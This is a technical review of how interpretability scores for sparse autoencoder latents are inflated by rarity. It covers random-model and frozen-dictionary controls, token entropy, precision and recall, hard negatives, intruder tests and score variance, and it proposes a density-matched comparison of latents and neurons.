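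Every SAE in the main experiments had exactly 32 latents active on each token. The team sampled 100 latents per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and measured the same model's fuzzing performance by AUC. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped.

Heap and colleagues say that Bricken's team, by contrast, found that automated scores effectively separated random from trained models. That is true of the test on output tokens, but not of the test on activations.

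### Why the control scored at chance

The control matters most for rarity because its latents were as sparse on average as all the others. For the largest model, the paper's appendix shows two latents from the control and two from the trained model at each of eight layers. The 16 control latents have an average fuzzing score of 0.49, compared with 0.85 for the 16 latents from the trained model.

Rare firing can inflate an explanation's score only if the explanation already catches many of the firings. It reduces the false alarms from an explanation that is only a few times too broad, but it doesn't help the explanation catch more firings. The explainer typically described control latents as firing on articles, prepositions, common words and punctuation. If such a description covers half of all tokens and is unrelated to when the latent fires, it catches half of the firings and raises false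 alarms on half of the silent tokens, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The control also limits how much unintended clues in the test format, such as the position of the marked tokens, could have raised the other scores. The same pipeline built the control's tests, and the scoring model gained nothing from any such clues in them.

A comparison across model sizes supports the same conclusion. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. With 32 latents active in both, the mean density fell from about 0.1% to 0.012%. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, where they did not improve even though latents fired one-eighth as often on average.

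Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rose in the other versions because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific. But their metrics stayed stable when they varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the layer's width on Pythia-160M, which casts some doubt on this explanation. Something else about larger models may be responsible.

SAEs that had barely been trained also scored lower, despite being sparse. The team trained SAEs for several layers of Pythia-1B on only a million tokens. These SAEs scored slightly lower than usual in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones. Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE also scored low, with a median fuzzing score of 0.55.

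The control is an extreme case, though. Its embeddings were noise, so probably nothing in the text could predict when most of its latents fire. It shows that rarity alone is not enough for a high score, but it can't show how much rarity adds when an explanation is partly right.

Even some control latents may have followed a simple rule. All ten example passages for the two latents from layer 28 begin with the marker that opens a document, which suggests that these latents respond to position. The explainer described them as firing on function words and punctuation, and they scored 0.51 and 0.44. If they respond to position, the explainer missed the pattern, so being rare and simple did not raise their scores.

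### Token entropy as a measure of narrowness

Random models can produce high scores because random processing preserves a token's identity. If every appearance of "record" enters the model as the same vector, the vectors that come out will usually resemble each other, and an SAE can assign a latent to them.

Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which an activation vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists many properties that are rarely present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W × noise. The directions change, but the vector is still a sum of a few rare properties, so a sparse dictionary can still describe it. They also found that the outputs of random networks were easier to describe sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding sparsity matters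 more in random language models. The control suggests that added sparsity alone does little for interpretability scores.

To measure how closely latents follow single tokens, the team used entropy. For each latent, they took the top examples shown to the explainer and calculated the share of total activation, q, that falls on each distinct token. The entropy is

H = −Σ q log q,

summed over the tokens. It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them.

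Token entropy measures one kind of narrowness separately from density, since latents for "the" and "spectrum" would both have zero entropy even though "the" is far more common. But it misses narrow concepts that involve many tokens. The citation latent, for example, would have fairly high entropy because volume and page numbers vary. Using only top examples also leaves out other tokens that activate the latent weakly.

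Entropy stayed low in every layer of the random models but rose with depth in the trained models. The team also plotted each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score in Pythia-6.9B. In all three random versions, latents with lower entropy tended to score higher. This link was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and a high score. The control's latents had high entropy and low scores, with no visible correlation between the two.

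The appendix lists ten latents from layers 0 to 16 of a re-randomised model that kept its embeddings. The six with the lowest entropy (0.12 or less) scored between 0.83 and 0.97, and the other four scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

### Were the high scores deserved?

A latent that fires on every occurrence of the word "record" and nothing else deserves a high score if its explanation names the word. The appendix has such a latent, which scored 0.97. In cases like this, the random model scores well because the latent is narrow. The score is not inflated, since the explanation would also work on ordinary text.

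Many other explanations in the appendix fit less well. One latent in a random model fires on "hand", and three of its five examples are the phrase "on the other hand". Its explanation describes body parts and objects held in the hand, yet scored 0.92. Another fires on "unted" in words like "daunted" and "haunted". The explainer wrote that it fires on "ol", often as a suffix, and that explanation scored 0.93. The scoring model may have accepted any marked word ending, and that rule alone would reject most randomly marked tokens.

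The trained model also benefits from this leniency, including on the high-entropy latents that set it apart from the random models. One of these latents appears to fire on house numbers in European addresses. Its explanation describes numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal documents, and scored 0.96. Another fires on the surnames of famous actresses in all five of its examples. Its explanation covers surnames in general, and scored 0.90. Five examples can't rule out that the latent also fires on other surnames, but both explanations look much too broad. Both scores could be inflated, even if the latents represent something that a random model could not learn.

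### Replies to the random-model result

Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result and attributed it to a flaw in the metric. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that random models score well because they still produce single-token latents, which are the easiest kind for a language model to explain. The entropy results support this. The same commenter gave a latent that tracks a token's position as an example of one an SAE would not find in a random model. In another reply, a commenter offered to bet that latents from random models are much lower in quality than those from real models.

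Heap and colleagues do not dispute that trained models yield more abstract latents, but they argue that average interpretability scores fail to show it. They also note that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A random language model has an advantage over a random chess model because language is full of rare words that already carry meaning, whereas a useful concept in chess need not be rare.

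*SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B and also found only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model. The trained model did clearly better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. But ordinary classifiers also do worse on random models, so part of that gap may come from the models rather than the SAEs. The random model did better on one test, which checks whether changing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected.

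A measure that doesn't rely on explanations separated trained models from random ones more consistently. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with the random-model study, measured how latents before a model component affect latents after it. In every comparison, each latent influenced fewer others in trained models than in random ones. This suggests that training creates structure that interpretability scores don't capture.

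### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary, and compared a fully trained SAE with three others:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns freely.
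- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, so training can change only the threshold at which each latent fires and the decoder.

The interpretability test used 200 latents from each dictionary that averaged 160 active latents per token. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its top passages, then used the description to tell 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that didn't. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on average, and the trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

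The soft-frozen decoder's latents aren't very random, so its result isn't strong evidence that random latents are as interpretable as learned ones. The score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this encoder was free to learn. The decoder also had considerable freedom. If u is a latent's starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE can move the latent to 0.8u + 0.6v, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. The closest of 73,728 random directions in this layer would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with v.

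Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction is below one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment between the soft-frozen latents and most features, but it still allows a similarity of 0.6, so the latents could have learned a great deal about real features. They chose 0.8 because the directions in a normal SAE had also moved little early in training, when reconstruction was already close to its best.

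The frozen encoder is a better test of whether rarity is enough, because each of its latents fires when the activations align strongly enough with a random vector. The average number of active latents was the same as in the trained dictionary. Since no score can exceed 1, the trained latents' mean of 0.90 implies that at least two thirds of them scored above 0.7, more than twice the share with a frozen encoder. Sparse firing along random directions was therefore not enough to match the trained latents.

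Still, 30% is high for latents with random directions. Part of the explanation may be the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where even random directions had top examples with a common theme. A high threshold would turn such a direction into a rarely firing unit with a recognisable topic. Because the test picks its silent passages at random, few of them would be on that topic, so a description that is too broad could still score well. Measuring the latents' sensitivity would help separate these effects.

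The same leniency could hide differences between the soft-frozen and trained dictionaries, whose scores are both close to the maximum. The 0.02 gap also comes from only one training run of each dictionary.

The dictionaries differed more clearly on other measures. The trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen decoder and 48% for the frozen encoder. Classifiers that could use only the single best latent for each labelled concept were significantly more accurate with the trained SAE in 21 of 30 comparisons across models and layers.

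Testing latents one at a time may be unfair to SAEs, which could represent concepts with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues respond by letting the classifier use five latents, and report a gap of only 3% to 8% between the trained SAE and the best restricted one. These percentages understate the gap, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. On layer 12, for example, accuracy was 0.85 for the trained SAE and 0.80 for the best restricted one, which is about 15% less improvement over guessing.

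Korznikov and colleagues have also softened their conclusion. In the first version of their abstract, they concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they concluded only that existing metrics aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The interpretability results fit the later conclusion better.

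### Did the latents have equal densities?

Both studies matched the average number of active latents, and therefore mean density, but not the densities of individual latents. Neither appears to compare how those densities are distributed, and the distributions could differ a lot. In a random Pythia model, a latent for "the" would fire on several percent of tokens and a latent for "spectrum" on almost none. The control has no common or rare words to learn, so its latents might have more similar densities.

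The matched averages still limit how many latents can fire often. Densities can't be negative, so at most half of the latents in a dictionary can have more than twice the mean density, and at most a tenth can have more than ten times the mean. In the largest Pythia dictionaries, at least half of the latents must fire on less than 0.025% of tokens, and at least nine in ten on less than 0.13%. If some latents never fire, these limits are looser for the rest. In the Gemma dictionaries, where at most 1% of latents were dead, about nine in ten must fire on less than 2.2% of tokens.

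Nearly all the latents in every version were therefore rare. At such low densities, an explanation that covers twice as much as it should loses almost none of its score, so making a latent even rarer could hardly raise its score. Differences in density are very unlikely to explain why the random models scored far above the control, which scored near 0.5. They could matter more for the small gap between the soft-frozen and trained dictionaries.

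Korznikov and colleagues did limit a smaller comparison, on the image model CLIP, to rarely firing latents. They chose latents with an activation frequency below 0.1% from both trained and completely random SAEs, and looked at images from several levels of activation. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random latents was not always sharp. They did not score these latents, so the comparison is only qualitative.

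### Rare features that trained SAEs miss

A synthetic experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the idea that latents fire rarely because they follow rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can find rare features by building artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known random directions. Some directions were present in about 6% of samples and others in three in a million. Each sample contained 20 directions on average.

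They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43% but also missed the rarest.

These features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, and a language model may not represent 32 features per dimension. But if real SAEs behave similarly, a latent that fires rarely is less likely to match one of the model's own features than a latent that fires often, even if the rare latent has a high interpretability score.

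## Which measurements separate interpretability from rarity?

To avoid overrating rare units, a test has to count false alarms at the rate they occur in ordinary text, which takes a lot of text when units rarely fire. A unit with a density of 0.00001 needs 5 million random tokens to fire 50 times on average, while SAEBench's default budget is 2 million tokens.

Running the language model over that much text takes little compute. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used 524 GPU-hours to find the strongest passages for 16,384 latents in about 2.3 billion tokens. At that rate, 5 million tokens take a little over one GPU-hour. It takes more work for a person or another language model to read the text and judge whether the explanation applies.

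### Sampling every strength and weighting the results

Because the activations are already recorded, researchers can choose which passages to have judged. They can pick many passages from the groups that matter and few from the rest, then weight each judgment by its group's share of ordinary text divided by that group's share of the sample. The weighted result has the same expected value as the result from a random sample, but it varies much less for a rare unit.

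Suppose the citation latent fires in 0.2% of passages and the explanation is "legal text", which covers 4%. A keyword filter splits the silent passages into those that might be legal, which make up 5% of all text, and the rest. The scoring model classifies 200 passages from each of the three groups. It labels all 200 active passages as legal text, along with 152 of the possibly legal ones and none of the rest. False positives therefore make up 76% of 5%, or 3.8% of all text, so the precision is 0.2/(0.2 + 3.8), or 0.05. The same explanation would score about 0.98 on a balanced detection test with random silent passages.

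Confirming that an explanation is precise is much harder. If "citations of court decisions" produced no false alarms in either silent group, the true false-alarm rate in each could still be as high as 1.5%, and precision as low as 0.12. If it produced none in 1,000 possibly legal passages and 5,000 others, the lower limit on precision would rise to about 0.74.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of weighting in their crowdsourced study of vision neurons. They approximated the theoretically best plan, which samples each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation. Labelling every image for one neuron and one explanation would have cost about $600. The sampling and their method for combining raters' answers together cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720. Sampling by activation alone also beat uniform sampling, but by a smaller margin.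 Activation-only sampling would help least with over-broad explanations, because they fail on inputs where the neuron is silent, and it rarely picks those.

Weighting doesn't correct the scoring model's mistakes. For the citation latent, a false alarm on one in 500 passages where it is silent would halve the precision of a perfect explanation. A second model could check every passage the scoring model marks as a match, which would take little compute because there are few of them. Researchers could also measure how often the scoring model errs by including explanations such as "the word 'spectrum'", for which a text search gives the right answers.

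### Silent passages that resemble the active ones

Another remedy is to test explanations on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the ones where the unit fires but where it doesn't fire. Suppose a unit fires in 0.1% of passages, and its explanation covers all of those plus an equal number where it doesn't fire. With random negatives, the explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.9995. If half the negatives come from the passages it wrongly covers, its balanced accuracy drops to 0.75.

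EleutherAI used the SAE to look for such passages. For each latent, the team found neighbours, meaning latents whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity to its own, and used the text that activates them as counterexamples. A latent for "stop" after "don't" might have a neighbour for "stop" in other phrases. But neighbouring latents can also fire together, and the method did not fully account for this, so the team left the results in an appendix. The team also suggested searching for text with similar embeddings and replacing the active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the latent.

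Decoder neighbours are a poor choice for comparing different kinds of unit. A larger dictionary tends to contain closer neighbours, which would make the test harder for its latents, and neurons may have no close neighbours at all. Searching by the meaning of the text avoids these problems because it works the same way for any unit. Bricken and colleagues' near misses, which show a unit's strongest tokens in other contexts, are also available for every unit.

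Hard negatives take little more effort to test than random ones. However, the score depends on how closely they resemble the passages that activate the unit, so it doesn't measure the explanation's precision on ordinary text. Researchers can recover that precision by weighting the results if they know how common each group of passages is and also test some random passages.

### Reporting precision and recall separately

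Precision and recall can be calculated from existing judgments, and reporting them separately can reveal problems that don't show up in a single score. In EleutherAI's fuzzing test, each latent had 50 correctly marked examples and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a scoring model that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI found that fuzzing largely agreed with detection on activating examples but failed badly on the wrongly marked ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal numbers, but separate rates are needed to show where the mistakes are.

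Puri and colleagues' FADE framework splits the score further, into three measures of how well an explanation fits a unit's activations and a fourth, faithfulness, for the unit's effect on the model's output.

Clarity tests whether text written from the explanation activates the unit more strongly than random sentences do. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC is the chance that a written text has a higher peak activation than a random sentence. Suppose a latent never fires on random sentences and fires on a share s of the written texts. If ties count as half, AUC is (1 + s)/2, so clarity equals s, the latent's sensitivity.

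The other two measures use natural sentences that a language model has rated for the concept in the explanation. Responsiveness applies the same formula to sentences with and without the concept. Purity is the average precision of the unit's activation as a predictor of the concept. It falls when the unit activates strongly on unrelated text, which in this report's terms is mainly a failure of the explanation's recall.

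One latent fired on phrases about having something "under someone's belt", and its explanation was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because most text written about belts did not activate the latent, and only this text showed that the explanation was too broad.

The team scored 1,000 units of each kind from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Approximate mean density | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
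|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Dense | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Latents, 16,000 in the dictionary | 0.43% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents, 65,000 in the dictionary | 0.17% | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Neurons did better than latents on clarity, and the rarer latents did worse than the less rare ones on all three measures. This is some evidence that ordinary tests fail to detect over-broad explanations of rare latents. Puri and colleagues think larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for the explainer to name.

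But neurons can get high clarity scores more easily than rare latents. A neuron has a value on every sentence, so any consistent difference between written and natural sentences, such as their length, can shift its peak up or down, and the formula counts either shift toward its score. A rare latent would stay at zero on both kinds of text. Shuffling the explanations among neurons would show how much of the neurons' 0.67 clarity score doesn't depend on what the explanations say.

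Purity has the opposite problem. For each unit, the team rated the 50 sentences with the strongest activations and 450 drawn equally from four bands: the bottom half of activations, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top 5%. A latent active in 0.5% of sentences is inactive throughout the lower three bands and in nine tenths of the top band. It would be active in about 61 of its 500 rated sentences, 24 times the natural rate, and the other sentences would seldom resemble those 61. Weighting the bands by their known natural shares could correct the rate.

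### Tests that need no explanation

A latent with a clear meaning can still score low if the explainer describes it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by showing the judge examples instead of an explanation. Its main test is intruder detection, which the Boltz-1 study also used. The judge sees five passages and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the test is repeated for every tenth.

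The two researchers judged 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2, themselves and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across latents, their accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.69 with F1 on fuzzing and 0.50 with F1 on detection. A faster version used a small text-embedding model to compare passages, but its correlation with the human results was only 0.48, probably because the embeddings barely reflected which tokens were active.

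Intruder detection still depends on density. Suppose a unit fires on a fraction p of passages, and the theme that the judge notices covers twice as many. An ordinary silent passage shares the theme with probability p/(1 − p), and the judge then has to guess. If the judge is otherwise always right, the expected accuracy is

1 − 0.8p/(1 − p).

This is 0.66 at p = 0.3 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. A latent that fired on a random half of all legal passages would therefore get a nearly perfect score, even though nobody could predict which half. Leaving out the explanation removes the explainer's mistakes, but random intruders inflate the scores of rare units as much as random negatives do, so hard intruders would help here too.

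In a variation from the same paper, all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different part of the latent's activation range. When four passages came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time, so weak activations often look different from strong ones. This test works however often a latent fires, but it can't measure interpretability by itself, because a latent with one clear meaning at every strength and a latent with no meaning should both score near chance.

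### Stable averages and unstable latents

The more repeatable the scores are, the smaller the differences between units these tests can detect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, with 1,000 randomly chosen latents each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. If two dictionaries were each tested once, their scores would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

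*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports much less stable scores. It compares the effects of five factors: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer, the wording of the explanation and the SAE architecture, of which it tested three. For detection on Pythia-160M, corpus accounted for 60% of the variance attributed to these factors, the draw for 20% and architecture for 1%. On a larger model, Apertus-8B, the figures were 46%, 17% and 15%. These percentages come from the appendix, and some in the main text differ, but corpus and draw matter more than architecture there too.

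Scores for single latents were especially unstable. The intraclass correlation measures the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and near 0 if the scores are noise. For detection across five draws, it was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. On Apertus, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict.

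The two sets of results are compatible because random errors cancel in an average. If each latent's score has an independent error of 0.06, the average of 1,000 latents has an error of 0.06/√1,000, or about 0.002. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.002 when the same 1,000 latents were scored each time, as errors of that size would produce. Two single latents would have to differ by about 0.17 before random error became an unlikely explanation. Redrawing the text adds more error, and much of it remains with ten active and ten silent passages per latent, as in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

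Averaging over more latents doesn't remove an error they all share. If rarity raises every latent's score by 0.1, the average will be 0.1 too high however many latents are scored. Chanin also scored a dictionary with random encoder weights and the same L0 as a trained one, using 200 latents per run. The random dictionary averaged 0.694 and the trained one 0.790. The difference, about 0.10, is more useful here than 0.790 alone because it compares trained latents with equally sparse random ones.

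There are three reasons to be cautious about the variance figures. A latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, so some of the corpus effect is real. The architecture comparison was between types of SAE, so it doesn't imply that a large gap between latents and neurons is noise. The simulation results also look odd. Their average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, and the draws ranked in the same order on both models. Chance differences between examples should not produce the same order in two models with different latents, so something else in the setup probably changed from draw to draw.

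Rare latents were also hard to include because each corpus had only 320,000 tokens. The team sampled 2,000 Apertus latents to get about 250 that were active enough, and requiring ten active passages would have removed half of those.

### A fair comparison of latents and neurons

Tian and colleagues reweighted units to equalise firing frequencies across dictionaries. This works when the groups being compared have overlapping frequencies. The frequencies of neurons and latents hardly overlap, so comparing them requires changing the criterion for when a neuron counts as firing. The following design combines that change with the other remedies.

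1. Take trained latents, neurons and principal components from one layer, plus latents with random encoder weights. Record their activations on 50 million tokens, which is about 11 GPU-hours at the rate for FADE. A unit with a density of 0.00001 would fire about 500 times.

2. Sort the trained latents into four density bins, each covering a factor of ten, from 0.00001 to 0.1. Give every other unit its own cut-off, so that its density matches that of a latent in the bin. Chanin's random dictionary used one cut-off for all latents, which matches only the average density. Aim for 200 units of each kind in each bin.

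3. Apply the same kind of cut-off to some trained latents that are naturally ten times denser than the bin. Without this group, only the latents' competitors would face the extra false alarms that a cut-off creates.

4. Have one explainer describe every unit from passages across its remaining activation range. Test each explanation on 200 other active passages, 1,000 silent passages similar in meaning to the active ones or the explanation, and 5,000 random silent passages.

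5. Weight the answers to natural frequencies and report precision, recall and F1, with the false-alarm rate on the hard negatives alongside. Have a second model check every yes, and include explanations with known answers.

6. Repeat the test with several draws and at least two corpora, and compare averages within each bin.

This comes to about 4,000 units and 25 million judgments per draw. EleutherAI's figures from July 2024 imply that a million prompts of five passages each cost about $125 with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One draw would cost roughly $600 with the first model or $13,000 with the second, before the second checks. If scores varied between latents as much as Chanin's results imply, 200 units per group could detect a difference of about 0.025. F1 on ordinary text probably varies more, so the smallest detectable difference would be larger.

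If latents beat neurons in the same density bin on a balanced test but not on natural-frequency F1, the balanced test has inflated their lead. If they lead on both, something other than density must explain it. If the random latents also do as well as the trained ones, the explanation is not what the encoder learned.

Neurons also need a score without the cut-off that matches their firing rate to that of latents, since they may fire often because they have many meanings. The matched comparison tests whether latents are easier to explain than equally rare parts of neurons, while the unmatched one tests whether latents are easier to explain than whole neurons. Natural-frequency F1 can be used for both if the scoring model's mistakes are rare enough.

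Latents below the lowest bin would still be missing. At a density of one in 10 million, collecting 50 firings takes about 500 million tokens, or about 115 GPU-hours. A study that omits these latents should report what share of the dictionary they make up.
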